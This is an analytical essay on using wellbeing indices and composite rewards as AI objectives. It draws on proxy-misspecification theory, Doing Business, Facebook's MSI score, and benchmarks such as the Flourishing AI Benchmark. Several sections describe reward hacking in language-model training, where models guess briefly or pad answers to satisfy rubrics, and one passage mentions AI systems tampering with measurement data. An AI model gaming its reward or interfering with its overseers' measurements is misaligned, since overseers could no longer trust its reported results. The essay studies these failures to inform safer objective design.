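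This reward has a correlation of 0.82 with quality in the untrained model's output, so it looks like a good proxy. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimization. At λ = 0.1, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82 because the good answer displaces the mediocre one. At λ = 0.02, average quality falls to 0.47 because the model now gives the poor answer 86% of the time.

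A measure can also omit something people value, or reward a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that even a small reward for a means can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a government earns 100 points for each hospital it builds but must save for 50 years to afford one, an average of 2 points a year. If its index also awards 5 points for every year in which savings are high, a system maximising the average score will keep saving and never build a hospital. Including income in the HDI creates a similar risk, because income matters mostly for what people can do with it.

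Finally, someone can change the data without changing the conditions it is meant to measure. Better statistics can reduce noise, and independent auditors can catch manipulation, but neither helps with a dimension the measure leaves out.

### A proxy that lists only some of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission becomes costly. Their model has five parts:

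1. The world has L attributes that people value, and their overall wellbeing, U, rises with each of them.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources. A function C, which also rises with each attribute, must not exceed zero.
3. Each attribute has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
4. Designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is less than L.
5. The system gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

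If this process converges, every unlisted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could improve its score by lowering that attribute further and using the freed resources to raise a listed one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a social media feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Overall value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are the easiest to measure, so the designers list only those. The table shows several cases that start from a hypothetical point where diversity and community wellbeing are high.

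| Objective | Revenue, engagement, diversity, community | Overall value |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 16 |
| Sum of revenue and engagement | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Geometric mean of revenue and engagement | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
| Sum of revenue, engagement and diversity | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8, 0 | 17.3 |
| Sum of revenue and engagement, with floors of 4 for the other two | 5.8, 5.8, 4, 4 | 19.7 |
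| Sum of all four | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

The feed can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, on its way from the first row to the second. Someone who checked the results then would conclude that the proxy worked very well.

In this example the loss is small because no attribute can fall below zero. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes wellbeing below any given level if two conditions hold. A large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and an unlisted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

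The first condition holds, for instance, if costs and benefits add up across attributes, no attribute becomes free to improve, and each one's *sensitivity* declines towards zero as it grows. Sensitivity is the wellbeing gained per unit of resources:

**Sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)**

Let x and y be the changes in income and forest from today's levels, and suppose each extra unit of income removes one unit of forest. If wellbeing is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), it is −2 today. It falls to about −148 after 5 extra units of income and about −22,000 after 10. A real forest can only shrink until it is gone, so real losses have a limit. Their size depends on how bad the conditions left out of the index can become.

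### Whether a better-designed measure escapes

The theorem applies whenever the dashboard omits any attribute, even if it lists 31 out of 32. Adding indicators can still help a great deal. In the feed example, listing diversity as well leaves the final state better than the starting point. The remaining omissions matter if they can do serious damage, as the UN expert group's omission of torture and forced disappearances clearly can.

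The theorem also applies to a geometric mean, because it covers any continuous proxy that rises with each listed attribute. A geometric mean keeps the listed dimensions in balance, but no averaging rule gives weight to an unlisted dimension.

A floor helps only if it applies to the attribute that would otherwise fall. In the example, floors on revenue and engagement would have changed nothing, while floors on the other two attributes produced nearly the best outcome. In the model, such a floor limits the possible loss by raising the attribute's minimum. But designers have to identify and measure an attribute before they can set a floor for it, and they may have left it out because they couldn't measure it.

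### The remedies that the model supports

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the proxy becomes safe if the system holds every unlisted attribute constant. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in wellbeing, provided the proxy assigns the listed attributes the same value as people do. This constraint can be very restrictive. The feed at (1, 1, 7, 7) could not improve, because its resources are fully in use and any useful change would reduce diversity or community wellbeing. Making a system avoid affecting things nobody has listed is also hard.

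Their other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. If the system can waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it could destroy much of an unlisted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one. If it wastes nothing, designers can list the attributes to which wellbeing is most sensitive, let the system make a small improvement, and then choose again. Wellbeing rises at each step until it is as sensitive to an unlisted attribute as to the listed ones.

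Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if wellbeing has diminishing returns and resource costs don't fall as attributes grow. At each step, the proxy includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds the rest constant. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the feed could first give up some diversity for revenue to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), then give up some community wellbeing for engagement to reach (5, 5, 5, 5).

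These proofs support reviewing an objective often, but they assume that designers know how much every attribute currently matters, including those they can't put into the proxy. They also assume that the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) points out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI optimization cycles are fast. A statistical office that surveys loneliness once a year can't correct a system that revises its plan every hour.

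AI developers already use a version of this remedy. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a training method that revises the scoring criteria in response to the model's errors while preserving what the original criteria were meant to require.

### Doing Business: changing the data

The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports scored up to 190 economies on how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The reports ranked economies by their average score across topics such as starting a business and obtaining construction permits. Governments treated the ranking as a target. India aimed for the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. In India, the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so reforms that affected only other cities did not raise the country's score.

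Critics thought the target did harm. The Oakland Institute's *A Landmark Victory* (2021) argues that it pushed governments to dismantle labour rights and social and environmental safeguards. The institute campaigned against the ranking, and governments had other reasons to attract investors, so it is hard to know how much the index contributed. But the index did give governments an incentive to weaken these protections, because it could count a rule that protected workers or rivers as a cost to business without measuring the rule's benefits.

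The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business reports on 16 September 2021 because of data irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions (World Bank, 2021). NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue ‘Doing Business’ report* says that the law firm WilmerHale found irregular data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. Corrected figures put China 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) explains that national governments pressured World Bank insiders, who in turn pressured the researchers.

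*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* (Gold, 2021) reports that the investigation found Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's former chief executive, had applied pressure to improve China's ranking. Georgieva, by then managing director of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the finding. The IMF's board called for a thorough review of her alleged role, and in October 2021 it kept her in post after finding that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly (IMF, 2021).

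Pressure on the data is a different failure from pursuing an incomplete target, and no choice of weights or averaging rule would have prevented it. An AI system that can edit a database, or influence the people who fill it in, could do what the officials did, and may find that easier than improving the conditions being measured. Its designers therefore need to prevent it from interfering with the measurement.

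### Facebook's score for meaningful interaction

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the company would prioritize posts that started conversations and meaningful interactions. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their wellbeing. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found from internal documents that the company was also worried about declining comments, likes and reshares.

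Facebook measured success with a weighted sum of what users did, called *meaningful social interactions* (MSI).

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that the documents gave replies to event invitations 30 points, while CNN reports 15. A comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. The company could multiply the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger would then earn 9 points, as much as nine likes at full value, whether it was kind or insulting.

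The change had some of the intended effects. Users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, and time spent on the platform fell, as Facebook had predicted. But in surveys that summer, many users said the quality of their feeds had declined. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also found that publishers and political parties were adapting. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%.

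Facebook's formula failed because it did not measure whether a post was true or civil, and because publishers learned to produce whatever it rewarded. The evidence for the platform's wider political effects is weaker, because the parties were explaining their own behaviour. A company spokesman also noted that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

Facebook's reaction emojis show how much a single weight can matter. Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported that the algorithm had counted each one as five likes since 2017. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected to the emphasis on anger, because "love" and the other new reactions had the same weight and the consequences were unintended. That objection seems fair, but unintended consequences are to be expected from an incomplete proxy. In 2019 Facebook's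 data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Nieman Lab (2021) reported that when Facebook set the weight on "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

Another fix met more resistance. The algorithm boosted posts predicted to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of users. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health information in spring 2020. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg would not accept "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a memo. The proxy had become a goal in its own right, so the company judged fixes partly by how much they lowered it.

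The score also had no upper limit. Facebook could demote an ordinary harmful post by halving its score, but the posts that most needed demoting had extreme scores. A few scored as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top of the feed.

### Capping each component

Language models provide more controlled evidence, because researchers can compare the reward a model receives with a separate measure of quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied a single reward model, a program trained to predict people's ratings. Past a certain point, results got worse as the predicted ratings rose.

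*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) extended this to a sum of rewards. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. When the model trained on either reward alone, an average of other text-quality measures rose and then fell. The paper calls the turning point a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of reward values differed from the two proxy points found separately.

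They then used constrained reinforcement learning to bring each reward to its proxy point and hold it there. This outperformed a fixed weighted sum and held up better when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too high or too low made the results worse.

For wellbeing indices, this is a reason to cap an indicator even when more of it is good, because it may stop being informative above some level. UNDP did not set the HDI's caps by checking where its indicators stop tracking how well people live, so they don't serve this purpose. Finding that point also requires some access to the true goal. Moskovitz and colleagues used ten training runs and a stand-in for human judgement, but a government can't repeatedly test its policies on a country from the same starting point.

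### Adding up rewards loses information

Girgis and colleagues trained their driving model with an adapted version of GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to the others. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding up the rewards before this comparison discards information. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, GRPO gives them relative scores of −0.71 and 0.71. If the second earns both rewards, the scores don't change, so the model learns no more from a complete success than from a partial one.

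GDPO instead compares the answers on each reward separately and then adds the results. An answer that succeeds on both rewards gets 1.41, twice as much as an answer that succeeds on one. Comparing the rewards separately also stops one from dominating just because it varies more than the others. *Decomposer* (2026) describes this problem in a model that converts music into programs.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, a difficult school competition.

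| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Add, then compare (GRPO) | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Compare, then add (GDPO) | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, with brevity rewarded only if the answer is correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, with brevity rewarded only if the answer is correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Preserving the information recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Making the length reward depend on the accuracy reward helped more, and with GDPO the model's answers became more accurate and much shorter than before training. Changing the weights was unreliable. Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the model's behaviour, because brevity was still much easier to achieve than accuracy.

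### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a choice between two ways of answering. A quick guess is always short and is correct with probability η. A careful answer is short and correct with the same probability η, and is otherwise correct but long with probability ρ. The table uses the paper's values of 0.1 for η and 0.9 for ρ.

| | Quick guess | Careful answer |
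|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 91% |
| Short | 100% | 10% |
| Expected sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Expected geometric mean | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Expected sum, with brevity counted only if correct | 0.20 | 1.01 |

The sum favours guessing, although nine in ten guesses are wrong. Li and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of GRPO, any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one eventually leads the model to guess, even if it starts out mostly answering carefully.

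The geometric mean avoids this result because it gives no credit for a single success. But it scores the two behaviours equally, since both succeed on everything 10% of the time. Only the last rule, which Li and colleagues call gating, scores the careful answer higher. In their experiments, a model trained on the plain sum solved 22% of mathematics problems within four attempts, while one trained with gating solved 58%. Lowering the weight on the easy reward only delayed the collapse.

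Li and colleagues also found severe losses with constraints and with methods that first put the rewards on a common scale, as GDPO does. Liu and colleagues' results may have been milder because their goals were more compatible. Their limit of 4,000 tokens leaves room to reason, while one of Li and colleagues' examples rewarded answers under 200 tokens.

Gating requires a main goal. Li and colleagues choose it automatically by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the model least, which in their tests was always correctness. A wellbeing index has no main goal. If health were the gate, a system would earn nothing for better schools until health passed its threshold. Choosing health would also be a value judgement, which can't be made by comparing training runs.

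### Long checklists that leave things out

For questions without a checkable answer, developers often use a rubric, a checklist on which an AI judge marks each criterion separately. A rubric resembles a weighted dashboard, so it can be used to test whether a longer list of indicators prevents gaming.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates errors in judging whether criteria are met from gaps in the list of criteria. With a weak judge, measurement error grew during training. Among the medical criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

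Better measurement did not fix the gaps. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts, while similar judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things an answer should contain, and under 9% was on errors and other things it should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues note that it is easy to list what should be present and much harder to list every way of going wrong. It is likewise much easier to list what makes a society good to live in than to list every way it can go wrong.

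*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that the way developers add up the criteria matters too. Training on a weighted sum raised a small model's score on a medical rubric from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case.

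Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. A fuller version also gives a group no credit when the answer makes a serious error, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria and 35.0 on the rubric, which is better than the weighted sum on both but still far below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria. The groups are still combined in a weighted sum, so meeting one group can still make up for failing another.

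The researchers could see the problem before any training by editing answers and checking how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9. Designers of a wellbeing objective could run the same test on hypothetical policies, for example by checking whether letting remote villages empty out raises the score for rural roads.

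### Gaming one number or choosing among many

A single index concentrates gaming on whichever component is easiest to raise. *Doing Business* had this weakness, and so did the summed rewards, where brevity or a longer list of advice offset wrong answers. Using only one component doesn't solve the problem. *What Broke & Why* reports that a search agent trained on a single measure of answer quality also collapsed and began making excessive calls to its tools.

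A dashboard instead lets officials choose which indicators to stress, as Burger and colleagues warned. If a government changes nothing and each of 31 independent indicators is equally likely to rise or fall, it still has a 98.5% chance of finding at least ten improvements to announce. *Doing Business*'s successor, B-READY, carries this risk because it reports separate scores for regulations, public services and how efficiently firms can operate in practice, with no overall ranking. Governments have less to gain from altering any one figure, but more freedom to advertise their best scores.

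An optimizing system can use that freedom only if it reports on its own performance or chooses its own targets. For AI systems, the greater danger is therefore the concentrated gaming of a single index. A dashboard removes this danger only if people make the final choice, because designers who add weights so that the system can act alone turn the dashboard into an index.

Publishing every component of an index makes it easier to see which one is getting worse as the others improve, and naming the decisive indicators in advance limits selective reporting. Designers can also keep some indicators out of the objective and use them only as checks, as with the doctors' criteria, which revealed damage that the rubric's score had missed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does something similar during training, by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 steps. Such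 a check works only while nobody optimizes for it. If a government keeps replacing its planning system until one does well on the reserved indicators, those indicators have become part of the objective.

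## Wellbeing measures already proposed for AI systems

Among the wellbeing measures already proposed for AI, IEEE 7010 is a dashboard, the Flourishing AI Benchmark is a composite index, and Return on Flourishing combines a weighted sum with thresholds. So far, these measures have mainly helped people judge AI systems. The AI Economist went further by training a system to maximise a measure of welfare in a simulated economy.

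### IEEE 7010: a dashboard for designers

In 2020, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, a voluntary "recommended practice" for assessing how an AI product affects wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who served on the working group that wrote the standard, list its twelve domains in their paper *IEEE 7010*: affect (moods and emotions), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. The standard provides sample indicators for each domain, taken from established wellbeing surveys and statistics.

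An organisation that follows the standard works through five activities:

1. It analyses what the system does and whom it could affect, and interviews users and other affected people.
2. It builds a dashboard, recording each indicator's source, its domain, the reason for choosing it and any changes made to it.
3. It collects data before people use the product and repeatedly afterwards, including from a statistically similar population.
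4. It analyses the data and improves the product.
5. It repeats the process, refining the dashboard each time.

The comparison population is a strength. If loneliness rises among both a chatbot's users and similar people who don't use it, the chatbot may not be the cause.

The fourth activity is the least specific. Under the standard, the organisation makes most decisions about how to respond, because they depend on the product and its effects. Schiff and colleagues describe no weights, thresholds or other rules for choosing between designs when one indicator improves and another gets worse.

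*Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation* (Havrda and Rakova, 2020) describes an invented company developing an assistant that suggests games, reading and online content to parents and young children. The company hopes to help disadvantaged children but worries that parents will spend less time with their children. If the dashboard showed that children read better but spent an hour less with their parents each week, the company would have to decide whether that was acceptable, even though it has a financial interest in releasing the product. Havrda and Rakova propose involving governments and civil rights groups in shared monitoring and testing.

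When Schiff and colleagues wrote about the standard, there were no case studies of its use. Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, found that the standard helps designers define and measure wellbeing but doesn't tell them how to use an assessment to improve a design. They developed a method for that step and had novice designers try it. Experts rated the resulting concepts moderately high for feasibility, desirability and the plausibility of their benefits, but nobody measured whether the designs improved anyone's life.

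### The Flourishing AI Benchmark: a composite index of answers

The Flourishing AI Benchmark scores how well language models' answers support a good life. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, July 2025) introduced it with 1,229 questions in seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions had fixed answers, and many of those questions came from existing knowledge tests. The rest asked for advice, such as whether to pay off debt or save.

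Each dimension has three component scores. The *objective* score is the share of fixed-answer questions that the tested model gets right. For the *subjective* score, a language model acting as an expert in the dimension judges the tested model's advice. The *tangential* score covers advice on other subjects when the judge considers that advice relevant to its dimension. For example, the relationships judge may score an answer about retirement savings that mentions talking to family. The dimension score is the geometric mean of the three components, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

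The judges use a rubric of 25 yes-or-no questions. The largest positive weights go to answers that follow the dimension's principles, and an answer that would promote harmful behaviour loses 100 points, which reduces its score to zero. No question is directly about whether the advice is correct. The published positive weights add up to 30.25, but the formula divides by 32.5, so a perfect answer scores only 93 out of 100. That is close to the benchmark's target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary.

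OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the 28 models, at 72. Its dimension scores ranged from 43 for faith to 88 for finances. The table shows what its overall score would have been with a different faith score, and compares the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean.

| o3's faith score | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 43, as published | 71.6 | 73.4 |
| Left out of the index | 78.0 | 78.5 |
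| 83, the same as its health score | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| 10 | 58.2 | 68.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 67.3 |

At the published scores, the geometric mean does little to keep strong performance in one area from masking weakness in another, although Hilliard and colleagues write that it does this. It lowers o3's total by less than two points compared with the arithmetic mean, and o3 still came first. The penalty becomes severe only when a score is close to zero.

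For o3, one more point on faith would still raise the total as much as 1.9 more points on health. This incentive would be sensible if everyone agreed that faith is part of a good life, but people disagree about that. The benchmark builds on a measure by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh dimension, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture.

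The component scores show what a developer would have to change to raise a model's overall score. On faith, o3 scored 74 for factual knowledge, 43 for advice and 25 for answers to questions about other subjects. Doubling the score of 25 would raise its overall score from 72 to 74. A model trained to maximise the benchmark could therefore learn to bring religion into advice about debt or joint pain, whether or not the user wanted it. It could also learn to mention faith only in its best answers on the subject, because the judges score an answer on a dimension only if they consider it relevant to that dimension. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that this rule can fail to distinguish a complete answer from an incomplete one.

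### Same questions, different judges

Gloo, a technology company, sponsors the benchmark. The company says in *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs Across Key Dimensions* that it serves more than 100,000 faith, ministry and nonprofit leaders. Gloo now publishes a Christian version of the benchmark alongside the general one. Both use the same revised set of 807 questions and the same averaging rule (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*). The Christian version gives the judges Christian personas and adapts the criteria for judging advice.

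Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives results for 36 models in June 2026. The best scored 83 to 84 on the general version and 78 on the Christian one. The table shows the averages across models.

| Dimension | General judges | Christian judges |
|---|---|---|
| Faith | 80 | 50 |
| Happiness | 82 | 66 |
| Meaning | 74 | 59 |
| Finances | 84 | 72 |
| Relationships | 84 | 75 |
| Character | 70 | 61 |
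| Health | 81 | 75 |

The geometric mean of these averages is 79 with the general judges and 65 with the Christian judges. Changing only the faith score would lower the mean from 79 to 74, so most of the gap comes from the other six dimensions. Two groups can therefore agree on the dimensions, weights and averaging rule and still disagree about which answers are good.

Skytland and colleagues argue that the gap shows models defaulting to "procedural secularism", avoiding theological claims and emphasising personal autonomy. The models' answers do fit one set of criteria better than the other, but the scores can't establish which criteria an assistant should follow. A Christian user might reasonably choose the Christian version, but a developer who applied it to everyone would impose one group's standard on all other users.

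Gloo also sells AI products for this market. Its *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) reports that in December 2025, the models Gloo had tuned on Christian content scored 72 to 85 on faith under the Christian judges, while no model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI reached 60. Training can therefore raise the score, but this is weaker evidence that Gloo's models give better advice, because the company both defined the target and trained towards it.

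Changes in the scores over time are also hard to interpret. The average faith score on the general version rose from 35 in July 2025 to 79 in December, but the questions and the models had both changed. Between December and June, GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with fixed answers fell from 83% to 37%. Over the same period, the share of another model's answers on other subjects that the faith judge marked as relevant rose from 24% to 39%. Gloo could not explain this increase and noted that it does not control changes to the judge models. A system optimizing this score could be rewarded for a change in the judge.

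The benchmark rates single answers and does not measure what happens to the people who receive them. Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether a model's advice helps people flourish would require following them over time. Ruan and colleagues describe a study in which people assigned to more sycophantic chatbots for three weeks became less satisfied with in-person contact and more likely to return to the chatbot. An answer that seems warm and supportive to a judge could have the same effect.

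A newer benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), is also meant to cover many areas of life. Its designers found that some existing benchmarks count only harms and others emphasise benefits, and they accept that no definitive list of human outcomes is possible.

### Return on Flourishing: a weighted sum with a veto

Ruan and colleagues propose judging an AI project by how much it improves people's lives for the resources it uses. They measure flourishing, F, as a weighted sum of six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. *Return on Flourishing* is the change in F divided by the cost. They also propose an objective for AI systems:

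**R = αΠ + βF**

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. If AI makes goods abundant, Ruan and colleagues would let β approach 1, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal.

They do not want anyone to approve a project on the total alone. Their decision rule has five parts:

1. The project's Return on Flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it.
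2. No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time horizons.
5. The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

The formula alone can allow options that this rule excludes. For example, suppose a company is choosing among three ways to introduce AI into its offices. Every score runs from 0 to 100, the six dimensions have equal weights, α and β are both 0.5, and the threshold for each dimension is 50.

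| | Output | Financial | Relational | Each other dimension | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Design A | 80 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 56.7 | 68.3 |
| Design B | 75 | 90 | 45 | 60 | 62.5 | 68.8 |
| Design C | 68 | 66 | 60 | 60 | 61.0 | 64.5 |

A system maximising R would choose design B, which pays workers well but isolates them from one another. The rule rejects B because relational wellbeing falls below 50. It rejects A for the same reason and because F falls. Only C passes the first two parts of the rule.

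Giving flourishing more weight doesn't solve this. Even if α were 0 and β were 1, the system would choose B, because the financial gain outweighs the relational loss within F. The optimization has to include the thresholds as constraints, or people have to apply them before approving a design.

The company also has to apply the thresholds before it compares the designs by F. Otherwise C would fail the fifth part, because B has a higher F.

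Return on Flourishing also has a weakness as an objective because it is a ratio. A pilot that raises F by 1 for $1 million has twice the return of a programme that raises it by 50 for $100 million. A system maximising the ratio would choose the pilot even if the company could afford the programme.

Ruan and colleagues describe their framework as a decision aid, not "a ready-made universal reward function", and they have not calibrated its weights or tested it in a field trial. This caution is in tension with their proposal to embed flourishing directly in AI objectives. The decision rule is better than the rest of the framework because it states which losses are unacceptable even when the total is high. But the company can't apply the rule until someone sets the thresholds, which Ruan and colleagues want affected people to help decide.

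### The AI Economist: equality times productivity

In *The AI Economist* (2022), Stephan Zheng and colleagues trained a system on a measure of social welfare. Simulated workers with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for income. They learn by trial and error how to earn more with less effort. A second learning system, the planner, sets income tax rates and shares the revenue equally among the workers. Its main objective is equality multiplied by productivity, where productivity is total income and equality runs from 0, when one worker has everything, to 1, when all have the same.

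An earlier, 2020 version of the study reported that the planner improved this product by 16% over other tax policies, including one based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula. The workers also learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years, but the planner still did well.

The product looks like a compromise between two dimensions, but it works out as a weighted sum of the workers' incomes. The equality score is 1 minus a rescaled Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Multiplying it by total income gives the k-th poorest of N workers this weight:

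**2 × (N − k) / (N − 1)**

With four workers, the weights from poorest to richest are 2, 1.33, 0.67 and 0, so incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 100 score 66.7. If the richest worker lost 70 and nobody received it, the score would still be 66.7. This objective therefore doesn't always penalise destroying income, although it never rewards it, unlike the inequality-adjusted HDI.

Like GDP, it ignores what people give up by working longer hours. Zheng and colleagues trained planners on a second objective based on the workers' own preferences, including their preference for less effort.

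In 2021, members of the same team applied the approach to COVID-19. They simulated how US states and the federal government could respond, using a weighted sum of health and economic outcomes. In 2025, Seth Karten and colleagues replaced the workers with language models that played people with realistic incomes and backgrounds. Their planner found tax schedules that produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula. All these results depend on how well the simulated people represent real ones.

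| Proposal | Form | Weights | Thresholds | Who decides | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7010 | Dashboard with twelve domains | None | None | The organisation using it, after consulting affected people | No case studies by 2020 |
| Flourishing AI Benchmark | Geometric mean of seven dimensions | Equal for dimensions, fixed for the rubric | A target of 90, but no floors | Gloo and its partners, with AI judges | Scores for 36 models in June 2026, but no data on users' lives |
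| Return on Flourishing | Weighted sum with a five-part decision rule | Not yet set | For dimensions and groups, not yet set | The deploying organisation, with affected people and regulators | A hypothetical example |
| AI Economist | Equality × productivity | Set by each worker's income rank | None | The researchers | Simulations |

### Slow measurements and fast optimization

The AI Economist's planner received the results of a tax policy as soon as the simulation had run. In the real world, changes in wellbeing take much longer to appear. Life satisfaction seldom moves much from one week to the next, while a recommendation system can learn from every click. Van der Maden and colleagues call this mismatch a fundamental constraint, because neither people's lives nor AI systems are likely to change speed enough to remove it. The recommendation system therefore learns what people enjoy now,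 such as one more episode late at night, and not how they feel about it at work the next day.

This mismatch makes it harder to find out what caused a change in wellbeing, which is another obstacle on their list. A teenager may start eating differently because of pictures in an Instagram feed or because of a breakup, but the platform has data only on the feed.

Suppose a video service makes one small change a day, and each lowers its users' life satisfaction by 0.002 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After a year, satisfaction has fallen by 0.73 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a survey comparing users with similar non-users would need only about 120 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the total drop. Detecting the effect of a single day's change would take about 16 million people in each group. The company could therefore learn that the year's changes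 had done harm without being able to tell which ones to reverse.

Ruan and colleagues consider surveys too costly and slow for fast-moving settings, so they would add faster indicators from data that organisations already collect, such as sickness absence and use of health services. They note that some of these figures are ambiguous. For example, more people may use a counselling service because they are more distressed or because the service has become easier to reach. Van der Maden and colleagues also warn that it is unclear whether data on behaviour can replace people's own reports.

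One proposal is an intermediate layer of measurement, in which a service such as Netflix would regularly ask users how their viewing affects their sleep and long-term goals. Their answers would give the company some warning before life satisfaction changes. The company would still need slower surveys of life satisfaction to check that the quicker answers predict it, and would need to repeat that check as the system changes.

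Organisations can also slow changes to the AI system. They could keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for a year, or limit how much the system may change between surveys. Ruan and colleagues propose a similar comparison, a twelve-month rollout in which some business units receive the AI system later than others. These measures delay useful changes as well as harmful ones, and managers who want quarterly results may give up before the effects appear.

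A year may be too long for a study of how a language model affects its users. Of the 20 leading models that Gloo tested in December 2025, only five were still available for testing in June 2026. A year-long study of one of them would probably have ended after its developer had replaced it. The results could still guide the design of later models, but only to the extent that those models affect people in the same way.
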